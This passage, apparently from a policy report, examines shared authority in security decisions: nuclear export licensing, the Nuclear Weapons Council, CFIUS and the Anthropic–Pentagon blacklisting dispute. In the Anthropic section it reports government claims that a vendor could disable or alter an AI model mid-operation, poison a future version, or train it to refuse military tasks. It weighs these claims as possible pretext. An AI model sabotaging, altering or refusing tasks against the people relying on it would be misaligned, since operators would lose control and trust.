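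The commission also had less independence in gathering evidence than in voting. It relied mainly on the executive branch for information about inspections abroad, and its officials told GAO that they received too little to make their own assessment. The commission generally approved exports if the right agreements were in place and it had received no significant bad news. The executive branch therefore controlled much of the information available to the commission that reviewed it.

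After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speaking for three of its five members, asked the White House to move export licensing elsewhere so that the commission could concentrate on safety. GAO found that the export office had only 15 of the commission's roughly 3,300 staff positions. It saw too little reason to move licensing out of the commission, but called the choice a matter of judgement for Congress.

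### The Nuclear Weapons Council

The Defense Department decides what nuclear weapons the armed forces need and builds the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department, designs and builds the warheads and pays for them from its own budget. Missiles and warheads have to fit together and be ready at about the same time, so in 1986 Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council to coordinate the two departments.

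GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Council* (2015) describes a body with four members from Defense and one from Energy, the head of NNSA. Two committees of less senior officials prepare its decisions and pass issues upwards by consensus. A project to refurbish an ageing warhead needs approval before each new stage, either from the council or from the more senior of the two committees acting on its behalf.

The Defense Department could win any majority vote on such a council, but winning might achieve little. Officials told GAO that the council cannot direct the work of either department or change its budget. If NNSA cannot afford what the council has approved, the warhead will by default be late.

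Congress tried to strengthen the council in 2013 by requiring it to certify each year whether NNSA's budget request was large enough to meet the military's needs. Defense officials were unsure what certification meant. The council met the requirement by writing in a letter that the budget carried risks, which would grow if Congress cut the funding or if NNSA did not achieve its planned savings.

The officials who knew the most about NNSA's budget generally did not attend the committee meetings, because NNSA's committee members chose whether to invite them. Defense's budget officials generally did attend. The departments' written agreement dated from 1997 and did not explain the two committees' roles. Council officials had resisted updating it because they wanted to stay flexible, while other officials reported confusion and disagreement about procedures.

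When one department sets requirements and another pays for them, both also have poor incentives. If an earlier delivery date is worth $50 million to Defense but costs NNSA $200 million, Defense gains by asking for it. NNSA may then promise a date it does not expect to meet. NNSA did something similar with the W80-4, a warhead for a new cruise missile. Defense Daily's *DoE Should Delay Nuclear Warhead For Cruise Missile* reported that NNSA promised the first unit for 2025, citing the Pentagon's schedule and requirements set by Congress, although its own risk analysis pointed to 2026.

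By 2015 the estimated cost of one warhead programme had more than doubled in five years, and the council had postponed the first units of four programmes. Joint control was probably not the only reason. Congress had capped defence spending in 2011, and the council was overseeing four refurbishments, up from two in 2008. A department working alone can also underestimate the cost of a warhead.

A panel appointed under a 2013 law looked for deeper causes. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. At the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), Mies testified that the two departments had no affordable joint plan for the future of nuclear weapons. Augustine said that Defense no longer trusted NNSA to deliver on time and within budget.

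But much of the panel's criticism concerned the Energy Department's own management. Congress had made NNSA partly independent, hoping to give it a clear mission, but this led to duplicate staffs and confusion about who was in charge. Mies said that too many people could stop essential work, while those responsible for finishing it often had their decisions ignored or overturned. Responsibility can therefore become as diffused within one department as between several.

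Augustine made an exception for Naval Reactors, which designs and supports the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and called its performance world-class. The Navy and the Energy Department share this programme too, but a single director holds a post in both organisations and serves for eight years. The comparison is imperfect, because submarine reactors differ from warheads and the programme has its own long-established culture. Still, it suggests that two departments can share a technical programme successfully if one person has authority over both parts.

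The panel's final report, which Mies (2016) summarised in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, recommended a similar arrangement for the weapons programme, in which the energy secretary would be responsible for the mission and a director serving for at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. The White House would review the two departments' budgets and programmes together every year. Mies acknowledged that little in these proposals was new, since about 50 earlier studies had examined the same organisation and many had reached similar conclusions.

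A later panel, in the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), found that the situation had improved. But according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), overruns on NNSA's major building projects had grown since 2023. NNSA had 28 of these projects, with a combined estimated cost of more than $30 billion. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) also reported the increase. These projects are weak evidence against the council, though, because NNSA manages them itself.

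Miller and Rose (2026), in *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future*, want to remove responsibility for nuclear weapons from the Energy Department. Miller served on the 2014 panel, which considered an independent agency but concluded that a cabinet secretary should be in charge. A new agency would end the confusion between NNSA and the rest of the Energy Department, but it would not by itself stop the Defense Department from ordering warheads that another agency has to pay for. To prevent that, someone would need the authority to change the requirement and the budget together.

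### Matching the sign-off to the risk

Some nuclear decisions can be made without a cabinet secretary or a president. In August 2019 President Trump signed a memorandum on launching spacecraft that carry nuclear systems, such as the plutonium power sources on some Mars rovers. Before then, the White House approved every launch with a substantial amount of radioactive material. Under the memorandum, government launches fall into three tiers, and only the riskiest go to the president.

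| Tier | Launches covered | Who authorises the launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference amount used in international transport rules | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | Larger amounts; a chance of at least one in a million that an accident exposes someone to 5–25 rem; reactors using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after a safety board's review |
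| III | A chance of at least one in a million that an accident exposes someone to more than 25 rem; reactors using more highly enriched uranium | The president, after a safety board's review |

The safety board that reviews U.S. launches of spacecraft carrying nuclear systems includes officials from NASA and the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, among others. It looks for gaps in the sponsoring agency's safety analysis but does not vote on the launch. Several agencies can therefore contribute what they know without each having a veto, and one named official is responsible for the decision.

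The president also decides whether to launch reactors that use more highly enriched uranium, even when the risk of an accident is small, because the fuel could be useful for weapons. This rule allows foreign policy concerns to affect launch decisions without requiring officials to debate them before every launch.

The sorting depends on the accuracy of the analysis behind it. NASA, for example, has an interest in launching its own missions, and a slightly optimistic estimate could move one into a lower tier. The board can catch such an error in a launch it reviews, but it may never review a mission that wrongly stays in Tier I.

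The Energy Department's controls on nuclear know-how show what can happen when regulatory categories match the danger poorly. A company that wants to help build a reactor abroad, or license its reactor technology to a foreign manufacturer, must follow federal rules known as Part 810. Some activities have a general authorisation and need no application, while others need specific authorisation from the energy secretary after a review by several agencies.

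GAO's 1981 report examined 16 requests for specific authorisation that the secretary decided between March 1978 and May 1979. The secretary approved 14. Requests took six and a half months on average, and the secretary could not legally delegate even the simplest.

One company needed the secretary's personal approval to sell ordinary welding equipment to a nuclear component factory in a communist country, and by the time the approval came, the customer had stopped waiting. Another company lost a sale of two heat exchangers in the same way. That business went to a foreign manufacturer licensed by a different American firm, which had not initially asked for the secretary's approval.

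Meanwhile, a general authorisation let companies transfer the technology for manufacturing whole reactors to non-communist countries, even those that refused full-scope safeguards. The rules depended heavily on which side of the Cold War the buyer was on, so a welding machine could receive more scrutiny than a reactor design. GAO's *Nuclear Proliferation* later found that the department still had no objective standards for its authorisations.

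The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was better at separating routine cases from difficult ones. About 85% of the export licences it issued were for minor items, and it generally issued these on time. As the commissioners gained experience, they also left more of the major cases to their staff. They personally approved 60% of major export licences in the first year of the 1978 law and 36% in the third.

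The Part 810 figures are more than 40 years old, and in 2015 the Energy Department replaced the old geographical division with a list of approved destinations. The figures therefore show how the earlier design worked, not how long a company would wait today. They also don't separate the time spent consulting other agencies from the time spent waiting for the secretary's signature during the six and a half months, so they don't show whether the Energy Department would have been much faster alone.

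### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear officials can examine each case closely because they handle so few. The Energy Department received about 20 to 25 requests for specific authorisation a year around 1980, and the commissioners personally approved 38 export licences in the third year of the new law. The Commerce Department handles tens of thousands of applications a year. Officials can practically explain an exceptional nuclear shipment to Congress in public, but it would be impossible to do this for every disputed export of computer chips.

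Nuclear technology also changes slowly. India had enough fuel to run Tarapur until early 1983, so it could wait while Congress debated the 1980 shipments. Refurbishing a warhead takes years and is meant to keep it in service for another 20 or 30 years. If a reviewer of AI models took nine months to answer a question, as the State Department did over Tarapur, the developer might have released a more capable model by then.

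The government owns the nuclear weapons and the laboratories that design them, so a delay mostly harms its own programmes. The government can also order the work to continue, change the contractor or pay for more staff. When officials delay a private company's product, the company bears much of the loss and a foreign competitor may take its customers, as happened to the heat exchanger company.

Tiered approval depends on a hazard that officials can measure before they decide. They can weigh uranium, test its enrichment and estimate the radiation dose from a failed launch. But even in nuclear trade, officials can settle only some questions by measuring. The commissioners and Carter agreed about how much fuel would go to Tarapur and how enriched it was, but disagreed about what a deadline meant and what India would do if the fuel stopped.

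## How can a pretextual security claim be told from a real one?

When President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both sides published their reasons and Congress could compare them. But most security decisions come with only a sentence or two of explanation, so a pretext can look exactly like a genuine reason.

Secrecy is part of the problem, because the public can't tell whether a brief explanation rests on extensive classified evidence or none. Officials may also have several motives at once, as President Biden perhaps did over U.S. Steel. A useful test is whether they would have made the same decision for security reasons alone. American courts apply a similar test when someone accuses the government of retaliation, requiring officials to show that they would have reached the same decision for a proper reason, not just that they could have.

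Economic motives are especially hard to classify, because a country's industrial capacity can be a security matter. A restriction is more suspicious if it helps the industry's owners or workers but does nothing to secure the supply.

### Four tests

Outsiders can check several things without seeing the classified file.

| Question | Sign of pretext | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reason exist before the decision? | Officials announce the decision, then write the analysis | An emergency left no time to write it down |
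| Did officials consider narrower measures? | The restriction reaches far beyond the stated danger | Nobody can tell where the danger ends |
| Do officials treat like cases alike? | Only a company they dislike faces the restriction | Secret intelligence shows that the cases differ |
| Does the government act as if it believed the threat? | It keeps seeking business with the supposed threat | It cannot replace the supplier quickly |

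None of these signs is enough alone to show that a security claim is pretextual. Suppose one in five claims is pretextual, and officials write the analysis late in 80% of pretextual cases and 30% of genuine ones. A late analysis would then raise the probability of pretext from 20% to 40%. A second, independent sign with the same rates would raise it to 64%, and a third to 83%.

But the signs often have a common cause. An official in a hurry may both write the analysis late and fail to consider alternatives, so those two signs together may be evidence of little more than haste. The government's behaviour towards the supposed threat is usually better evidence than its paperwork, because ignoring a danger it believed was real could get people killed.

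### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

The fullest public record for trying these tests comes from a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

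On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to label the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

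Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled against the government on almost every claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that the government's security reasons appeared pretextual.

The timing counts heavily against the government. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated March 2, one working day after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions and after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before then. It had cleared the company to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had given it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

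The government put the whole administrative record on the court's public docket, so secrecy doesn't explain why the file was so thin. The record contains a contractor's background report dated February 26, but Lin found that it gave no evidence of the risks the department later cited.

The risks the government cited also changed during the lawsuit. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. On March 17 he told the court that this was reasonably likely. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that the company might "poison" a future version.

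Michael may have honestly misunderstood how Claude works. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected him if the department had raised its concerns with the company beforehand. An honest mistake is not a pretext, but officials who had relied on a mistake would be expected to reconsider the decision once they learned of it. The government dropped its main technical argument but continued to defend the designation.

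The government also had a weak case on narrower measures. The law that Hegseth cited allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and requires the secretary to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth declared that none was available, but nothing in the record, including his six letters to congressional committees, discussed any. The department could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The government later argued that ending its purchases would not deal with Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, but the memorandum had not mentioned that problem.

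Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was much broader than any supply-chain risk would justify. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

It is harder to say whether the department treated similar cases the same way. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, whose inner workings cannot readily be inspected. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised the concerns it did, so the companies were not in the same position. A better comparison is with the department's own earlier treatment of Anthropic. The two restrictions were in place the whole time the department was vetting the company, clearing it and praising its work.

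The department's behaviour is the most revealing evidence. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. That would have made little sense if he suspected the company of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. By April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. An earlier court order had suspended the government's actions, but it did not require anyone to use Anthropic's products.

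The six-month transition that Trump and Hegseth allowed is weaker evidence that they didn't believe the security claim. A military that depends on a product may need months to replace it, even if it distrusts the maker.

### The government's defence

The government said it doubted whether it could trust Anthropic because the company had insisted on restrictions beyond those in the law and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. It added that a contractor's testing might not catch a hidden change in a later model. Justice Department lawyers told a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. They also argued that judges should defer to the department's predictions about supply-chain risk because these fall within its expertise.

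Courts have sound reasons to defer here, because a judge cannot easily tell how dangerous it would be for an AI system to refuse a task in combat, and the department would bear the consequences if the judge guessed wrong. Thayer, who supported the government in court, points out in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

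The government also denied that its motive was to punish criticism. It argued that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department acted only when the company refused its contract terms. Government lawyers added that officials with that motive would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin took the same talks as evidence that the department wanted to make a public example of the company and might then have quietly made a deal.

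Lin also took evidence of motive from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials may be angry with a company because they think it is dangerous, so angry language does not prove that a threat is false. But a company's press interviews are weak evidence of whether its software is safe, so it is odd to count them towards a technical risk.

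### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review that exclusion. The court upheld it two to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The law that Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic had no remote switch for a model already in use, it shaped each new version through training,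 and the department would need new versions.

The majority also excused the lack of narrower measures. It said Hegseth could make a "clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

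Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, and she thought it covered deliberately subversive acts, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. Under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from a computer industry trade group, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

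Whether the department's security claim was pretextual depends largely on which danger it feared. If it feared secret sabotage, continuing to negotiate makes little sense. A signature on a contract would not stop a saboteur, and the government told Lin's court that its concern existed regardless of its contractual rights. But if the department feared that Anthropic would openly train later models to refuse certain military tasks, a signature would help, and it was reasonable to keep negotiating. That is a real security concern, although the usual remedy would be to buy from someone else. But that concern doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

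The evidence that the sabotage claim was a pretext is strong, but Hegseth's real motive is less clear. He may have wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, as Lin found, or to force it and other suppliers to accept his terms. Even the officials involved would have found these motives hard to separate, because Anthropic had refused those terms publicly.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In April, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order, and both sides agreed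 to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal against the August judgment as well.

The president and one department made these decisions within days, without a hybrid review body and without having to persuade agencies with other views. Pretextual security claims can therefore be made without a committee, and abolishing committees would not prevent them.

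### Relaxing controls on Nvidia's chips

A government can also relax a security control for money or a trade deal and then present the change as good for security. The Trump administration's decisions on Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China raised the suspicion that it had done this.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip in trade talks with China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

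In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure of processing power in Commerce's export rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ended its presumption of refusal for chips of this class and began to review applications case by case. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China relative to domestic sales.

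The administration argued that the exports would serve American security. Chinese developers who build their systems on Nvidia's chips and software would remain dependent on American technology, and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would lose revenue it could spend on improving its products. Nvidia's newest chips would stay off the Chinese market. Trump also said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

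The argument about dependence is serious because an export ban can create a foreign competitor that the United States has no power over. Critics reply that China intends to replace Nvidia's chips anyway, so the sales would give it computing power now without keeping it dependent for long. People can disagree in good faith because the answer depends on how quickly Huawei could catch up.

The timing makes the administration's account less convincing. The case for keeping Chinese developers dependent was as strong in April 2025, when the administration restricted the H20, as it was three months later. Officials may have changed their minds, or Nvidia may have persuaded them. But if Bessent's description was accurate, the restriction had also served as a bargaining tool, which would make it look at least partly pretextual. Officials may also have imposed it for security reasons and only later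 used it in the talks.

The government's share of the revenue has no obvious security purpose. On $10 billion of sales, a 25% share would raise $2.5 billion without changing how much computing power the Chinese buyers get. The testing requirement and the limit on volume fit the stated danger better. The administration also offered AMD similar terms, which counts against the idea that it was merely doing Nvidia a favour.

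On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department publicised a case against a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. The federal prosecutor called the chips "integral to modern military applications". A government can consistently license some sales and prosecute others, as it does with pharmacists and street dealers, and licensed sales at least let officials check the buyer. But the prosecutor's statement is harder to reconcile with any claim that the H200 is too old to be dangerous.

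Trade and revenue clearly played a part in these decisions, but the administration's public statements don't show whether it would have allowed the sales without them. In the Anthropic case, a lawsuit forced officials to produce their memorandum and emails. Nvidia had no reason to sue over a decision that let it sell more chips, and people who opposed the decision would have struggled to show a court that it had harmed them.

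### What patterns across many deals can show

Researchers can sometimes detect political influence across many cases when they cannot prove it in any one of them. Tingley, Xu, Chilton and Milner (2015), in *The Political Economy of Inward FDI*, examined 569 attempts by Chinese companies to buy American ones between 1999 and 2014 to test which features of a deal made political opposition more likely. Deals met more opposition in security-sensitive industries, but also in economically distressed industries and in those where China restricted American investors.

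Security therefore mattered, but other factors did too. Opposition based on Chinese restrictions on American investors looks more like trade retaliation, because those restrictions don't show whether a particular Chinese buyer is a spy. The finding about distressed industries is more ambiguous. Politicians may want to protect local jobs, but a struggling industry may also have few remaining suppliers, which would make a foreign takeover more dangerous. Unless researchers can measure that danger separately, they may mistake a security concern for a political one.

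The public also seems to care about reciprocity. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* (2020), Chilton, Milner and Tingley ran survey experiments in the United States and China that randomly varied details of proposed foreign takeovers. Respondents were more opposed when the buyer's country did not give similar access to companies from the respondents' country. The random variation makes this better evidence of cause than a comparison of real deals, but respondents had no classified briefings and no responsibility for the result.

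Political opposition to a deal is also different from a decision by CFIUS. *Foreign direct investment screening and congressional backlash politics in the United States* (Canes-Wrone, Mattioli and Meunier, 2020) examines the reaction in Congress. Members of Congress can pressure the committee, but they do not vote in it, and officials may resist them. Several CFIUS members reportedly resisted political pressure over U.S. Steel.

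The committee's own decisions would be hard to test because the president made only nine decisions between 2016 and 2025, and a few unusual deals could change any pattern in so small a group. Including withdrawn deals would enlarge the group, but companies withdraw for commercial reasons as well as political ones. Researchers would also need the secret threat analysis for each deal to compare deals with equal risks but different politics.

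The meaning of "security" has also changed over the years such a study would cover. In *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023), the law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang describe how governments have extended security reviews to many more kinds of deals. For example, Congress gave CFIUS authority over some investments that don't give the investor control, and other countries have set up similar bodies. Eichensehr and Hwang also ask whether judges will keep deferring to the executive as its security claims extend further into ordinary business.

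Some of this expansion is a reasonable response to new dangers. A company that holds millions of people's health or location records can be useful to a foreign intelligence service even if it makes nothing for the military. But a broader definition also makes pretext harder to find, because officials have less need to disguise an economic aim that the law already counts as security. In the two Anthropic rulings, for example, the narrower law required the department to allege something like sabotage, which the evidence did not support, while the broader law allowed it to rely on the company's open refusal to drop its restrictions.

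### Do more agencies expose pretext or give it cover?

An extra agency can expose a false security claim if it makes its own assessment and can make its disagreement known. In the U.S. Steel case, press reports that Defense and the Treasury saw no security risk gave outsiders their best reason to doubt the president's explanation. If five agencies each had an independent 30% chance of publicly disputing a false claim, at least one would do so about 83% of the time.

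The agencies did not act independently in the Anthropic case. After Trump posted his order, departments across the government began cutting off Claude, many within hours or days, citing his directive. An internal State Department message attributed the instruction to the president ("per POTUS"). Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had refused Carter's fuel exports, rejected a request to use Claude on February 28, though this decision was about its own computers, not a licence it had to judge by legal criteria. Someone who saw only how many agencies had dropped Anthropic might have thought that many experts had found it dangerous.

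The same thing happened on a smaller scale inside the Defense Department. Two senior officials, one responsible for acquisitions and the other for information technology, jointly recommended the designation to Hegseth. The only analysis behind their recommendation was Michael's memorandum. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI risks after a reorganisation, but Lin found that the rules had not changed.

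A committee can hide a pretext better than a single department can, because it can keep its disagreements secret. Outsiders know about the CFIUS split over U.S. Steel mainly from leaks, which may have been selective. The lawsuit against the Defense Department over its action against Anthropic produced dated documents, sworn statements and emails between the negotiators, so outsiders know more about the reasons for that action than about why the nine CFIUS agencies could not agree.

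## When authority is shared, does any agency own a failure?

If agencies keep their disagreements secret, outsiders will struggle to say who was at fault when a decision goes wrong, and sometimes the agencies don't know either. Suppose CFIUS lets a foreign firm buy an American data company on condition that foreign engineers cannot open customer records, and two years later one of them copies the records. Perhaps nobody had the job of checking who opened them. Perhaps Defense and Justice both had it, and each thought the other was checking. Or perhaps Justice had the job and spotted the problem, but could not punish the company without the whole committee's agreement.

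These three gaps need different remedies. Giving one agency the job would help if nobody was checking or if two agencies were relying on each other. It would not help Justice, which already knew the job was its own. The models of shared blame and effort mostly concern agencies that leave work to one another, but an agency without power may be working as hard as it can.

In many failures, an agency had both the job and the power to do it but did not do the work, so shared authority was not the problem.

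### Dubai Ports World

In 2005 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, agreed to buy P&O, a British shipping and ports company with commercial operations at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase in January 2006 after its initial review, without opening a full investigation. Officials below cabinet level handled the case, and Homeland Security obtained written security assurances from the company.

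The sale became national news a month later. The White House said President George W. Bush had learned of it from press reports after the committee cleared it. Treasury Secretary John Snow, who chaired the committee, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had not known about it beforehand either. Bush defended the sale and threatened to veto any bill that stopped it, but much of his party opposed him. In March a House committee voted 62–2 to block the deal, and the next day the company said it would give up the American operations.

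It sold them to a unit of the insurer AIG that had no experience running ports, according to *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report. Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment that year.

The agencies had examined the deal, so they had not all overlooked the risk, and no security failure followed. The officials who cleared it had the legal power to do so but could not defend it in a political fight. The secretaries who could have defended it were still learning about the case while Congress attacked it. This comes closest to responsibility without power, although better-informed secretaries might have lost the argument too, because some members of Congress saw foreign ownership of ports very differently after the September 11 attacks. A single large department would also have left a routine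 case to officials below its secretary.

The collapse also showed that Congress was the strongest check on foreign investment. Zaring (2009), in *CFIUS as a Congressional Notification Service*, counts 37 in-depth investigations and only one presidential block among more than 1,800 filings since 1988. Zaring argues that investors had more reason to fear Congress than the committee. One lawyer described a process in which a company with a sensitive deal explained itself to Congress before going to CFIUS. If Congress was the real overseer, it needed to know which officials to question.

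### Names on the certificate

The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 tried to make named officials responsible for each case. It required a lead agency for each review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. When the committee cleared a deal, the head of that agency and the Treasury secretary had to sign a certificate to Congress. They could delegate the signature, but after a full investigation they could delegate it no lower than a deputy secretary. A purchase by a company that a foreign government controlled also had to go to a full investigation, unless officials of at least that rank at both Treasury and the lead agency agreed that it posed no threat.

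Under these rules, a deal like Dubai Ports World could not go through without a senior official's signature. But an official can sign a certificate after reading only a summary, and Congress receives the certificates in confidence, so the public cannot use them to find out who was responsible. Cabinet members argued over the U.S. Steel case themselves, but the sale was so prominent that they would probably have done so without the 2007 law.

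### Who enforces the conditions?

The evidence is better on what happens after the committee clears a deal. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined how five agencies monitored mitigation agreements. Almost 230 agreements were in force at the end of 2022, up from about five in 2000. Since 2019, the Treasury has made itself a co-leader in monitoring every new agreement.

Some confusion remained about which agency did what. A 2018 law requires a monitoring plan for each agreement. The plan should name the agency with primary responsibility and specify how often it will check on the company. Energy wrote a detailed plan for each agreement. Homeland Security wrote none, because it thought the agreements and its own guidance were enough. Justice officials believed that the Treasury kept the plans for the whole committee, but the Treasury described only a tracker with summary details.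 This is a mild case of one agency relying on another for work that neither may have done in full.

Enforcement was a bigger problem. A monitoring agency can judge how serious a breach is and make the company correct it, but the committee can impose a fine only if every member agrees. The committee had no written procedure that set deadlines, named the officials who had to agree or explained how to settle disagreements. Officials told GAO that this made consensus hard to reach, took up staff time and delayed action against violations.

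The Treasury accepted GAO's recommendation to write a procedure. GAO reported that by April 2025 the Treasury had drafted one and asked the other members for comments, but still needed their consensus to adopt it. The committee had moved faster on old agreements. By February 2025 it had decided how to amend or end them and had promised to consider every two years whether to end them.

CFIUS had publicly reported only two fines by October 2023. One company paid $1 million for repeated breaches, including a failure to set up required security policies, and another paid $750,000 for not properly controlling access to protected data. According to WorldECR's *CFIUS* (2024), the committee then disclosed four more penalties from 2023, twice as many as in its entire earlier history.

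The lead agencies created in 2007 probably don't explain an increase that came 16 years later, after the agencies had recently hired more monitoring staff and the Treasury had published penalty guidelines in 2022. A low number of fines is weak evidence of poor enforcement, because Treasury officials told GAO that most violations were minor, such as a missed reporting deadline.

Agencies made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The number of agreements and sets of conditions they were monitoring fell only slightly, from 242 at the end of 2024 to 234 a year later. At the 2025 rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years. Some companies are checked more closely than this average suggests, because agencies visit riskier companies more often and many companies also have outside monitors.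 The long government shutdown in late 2025 may explain part of the fall in visits.

The reforms seem to have clarified who is responsible. In the 2005 internet backbone case, the Treasury blamed another agency for a task that was its own. By 2024, the agencies' main complaint about enforcement was that they could not get the committee to act. The comparison is loose because the earlier case concerned a withdrawn filing, not a signed agreement.

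### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, approved the helicopter routes near the airport and ran its control tower. The Army flew those routes under an agreement with the tower. The two agencies did not jointly decide individual cases, so this was an operating arrangement rather than a hybrid review body. It is still a useful test because a civilian and a military agency shared responsibility for the same danger, and investigators published much more about it than anyone has about a CFIUS case.

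The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, spent a year investigating the DCA midair collision. Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the east bank of the Potomac and crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. Its pilots were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, but the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet over the shoreline, a helicopter would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane, and the gap shrank if it flew further west. The errors permitted in the Army's older altimeters could add up to more than 100 feet, so a crew whose instruments showed 200 feet could be at the same height as an aeroplane.

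The FAA knew the route and the landing path, and the Army knew its altimeters, but neither noticed that the route left too little room for the altimeters' errors. Of the risks in this case, this one comes closest to having been assigned to nobody, although a proper review of the route might have found it.

### What the FAA and the Army knew

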